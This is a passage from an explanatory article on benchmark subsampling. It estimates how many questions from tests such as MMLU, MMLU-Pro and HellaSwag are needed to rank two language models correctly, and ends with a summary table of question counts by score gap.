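These results are compatible with those of Maia Polo and colleagues, who estimated MMLU scores from 100 questions with an average error of 1.9 points. That average corresponds to a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times as large, or 3.4 points. The 100 questions would then rank two models correctly 80% of the time if they were 2.8 points apart, and 62% of the time if they were one point apart.

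Yauney's team tested only the weighted sample from tinyBenchmarks, without the blend that adds IRT predictions. On MMLU, that simpler estimate has an average error of 2.4 points, which gives an MDAD of 3.6 by the same calculation. The measured MDAD was 3.7, though on MMLU-Pro. An error of two points is therefore acceptable for a rough estimate of how good a model is, but large for a comparison between models with similar scores.

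The calculation would be too pessimistic if the subset were too easy or too hard for both models, because the shared error would cancel out when their scores were compared. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but a lower MDAD. Two benchmarks can also have similar MDADs but different rank correlations. With ten questions, Anchor Points had an MDAD of about 6 on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but its tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. The models' scores covered a range of 50 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 24 on GPQA, so GPQA had more pairs of models with similar scores that the subset could rank wrongly.

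Some designers now try to rank models correctly as well as estimate their scores accurately. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reduced 350 programming tasks to 80 by searching for tasks that kept both the success rates and the pairwise order close to those on the full set.

### Leaders on saturated tests

None of the models in Yauney's MMLU data scored above 76%, so the MDADs don't apply directly to today's top models. Strong models disagree on fewer questions, which makes a given gap easier to detect, but the gaps between them are now often a point or less. Suppose exactly one of two top models is right on 10% of the questions. A test of 100 random questions would then rank them correctly about 62% of the time if their scores are one point apart, and 56% of the time if they are half a point apart.

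GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 0.4 points apart on MMLU. If they disagreed as often as models at that level usually do, reproducing their order 80% of the time would take about 3,750 of the 14,042 questions. On HellaSwag, where they were 0.1 points apart, it would take about 7,600 of 10,042. The smaller HellaSwag test would save about a quarter of the cost, but the difference it reproduced would be well within chance error.

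An evaluator who needs to separate models with similar scores would do better with a harder benchmark. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test of materials science but were 18.7 points apart on a new, harder one. Even 20 questions would usually be enough to rank two models that far apart.

### When ten questions are enough

Many comparisons don't involve models with similar scores. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Yauney and colleagues found MDADs of at most 5 for every method, even when they checked the rankings on fresh questions. About a third of the pairs among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters differed by less than that, compared with only 6.9% of the pairs between a small model and one with about 70 billion. They consider ten questions chosen by Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks enough for a rough idea of a model's ability. This advice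 is better supported for Anchor Points, since the MDAD of tinyBenchmarks with ten questions was 12.5 on MMLU and 16 on BIG-Bench Hard.

Ranking two models with similar scores in the wrong order may also do little harm. Brocai and Becker (2026) make this argument in *Pair Difficulty Matters* about language models that judge texts in pairs. These judges are most inconsistent when the two texts are similar in quality, and errors on those pairs hardly change the overall ranking. Likewise, someone who picks the worse of two models half a point apart loses only half a point. The argument is weaker for a developer who makes dozens of such choices during training, because small losses can add up.

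The table gives the approximate number of questions needed to rank two models correctly 80% of the time. The calculated figures assume an unlimited supply of questions, so they are somewhat too high for a real benchmark. Two "ordinary models" disagree on a quarter of the questions, and two "leaders" disagree on a tenth. Proving that a difference is real would take about 11 times as many questions.

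| Gap sought (points) | Questions needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 random | Measured on MMLU |
| 5 | 10 to 50 chosen by Anchor Points, or about 80 random | Estimated from results on MMLU-Pro |
| 2 | 250 to 500 random | Measured on several benchmarks |
| 1.5 | 800 random | Measured on MMLU |
| 1 | 1,800 random for ordinary models, 700 for leaders | Calculated |
| 0.5 | 7,100 random for ordinary models, 2,800 for leaders | Calculated |
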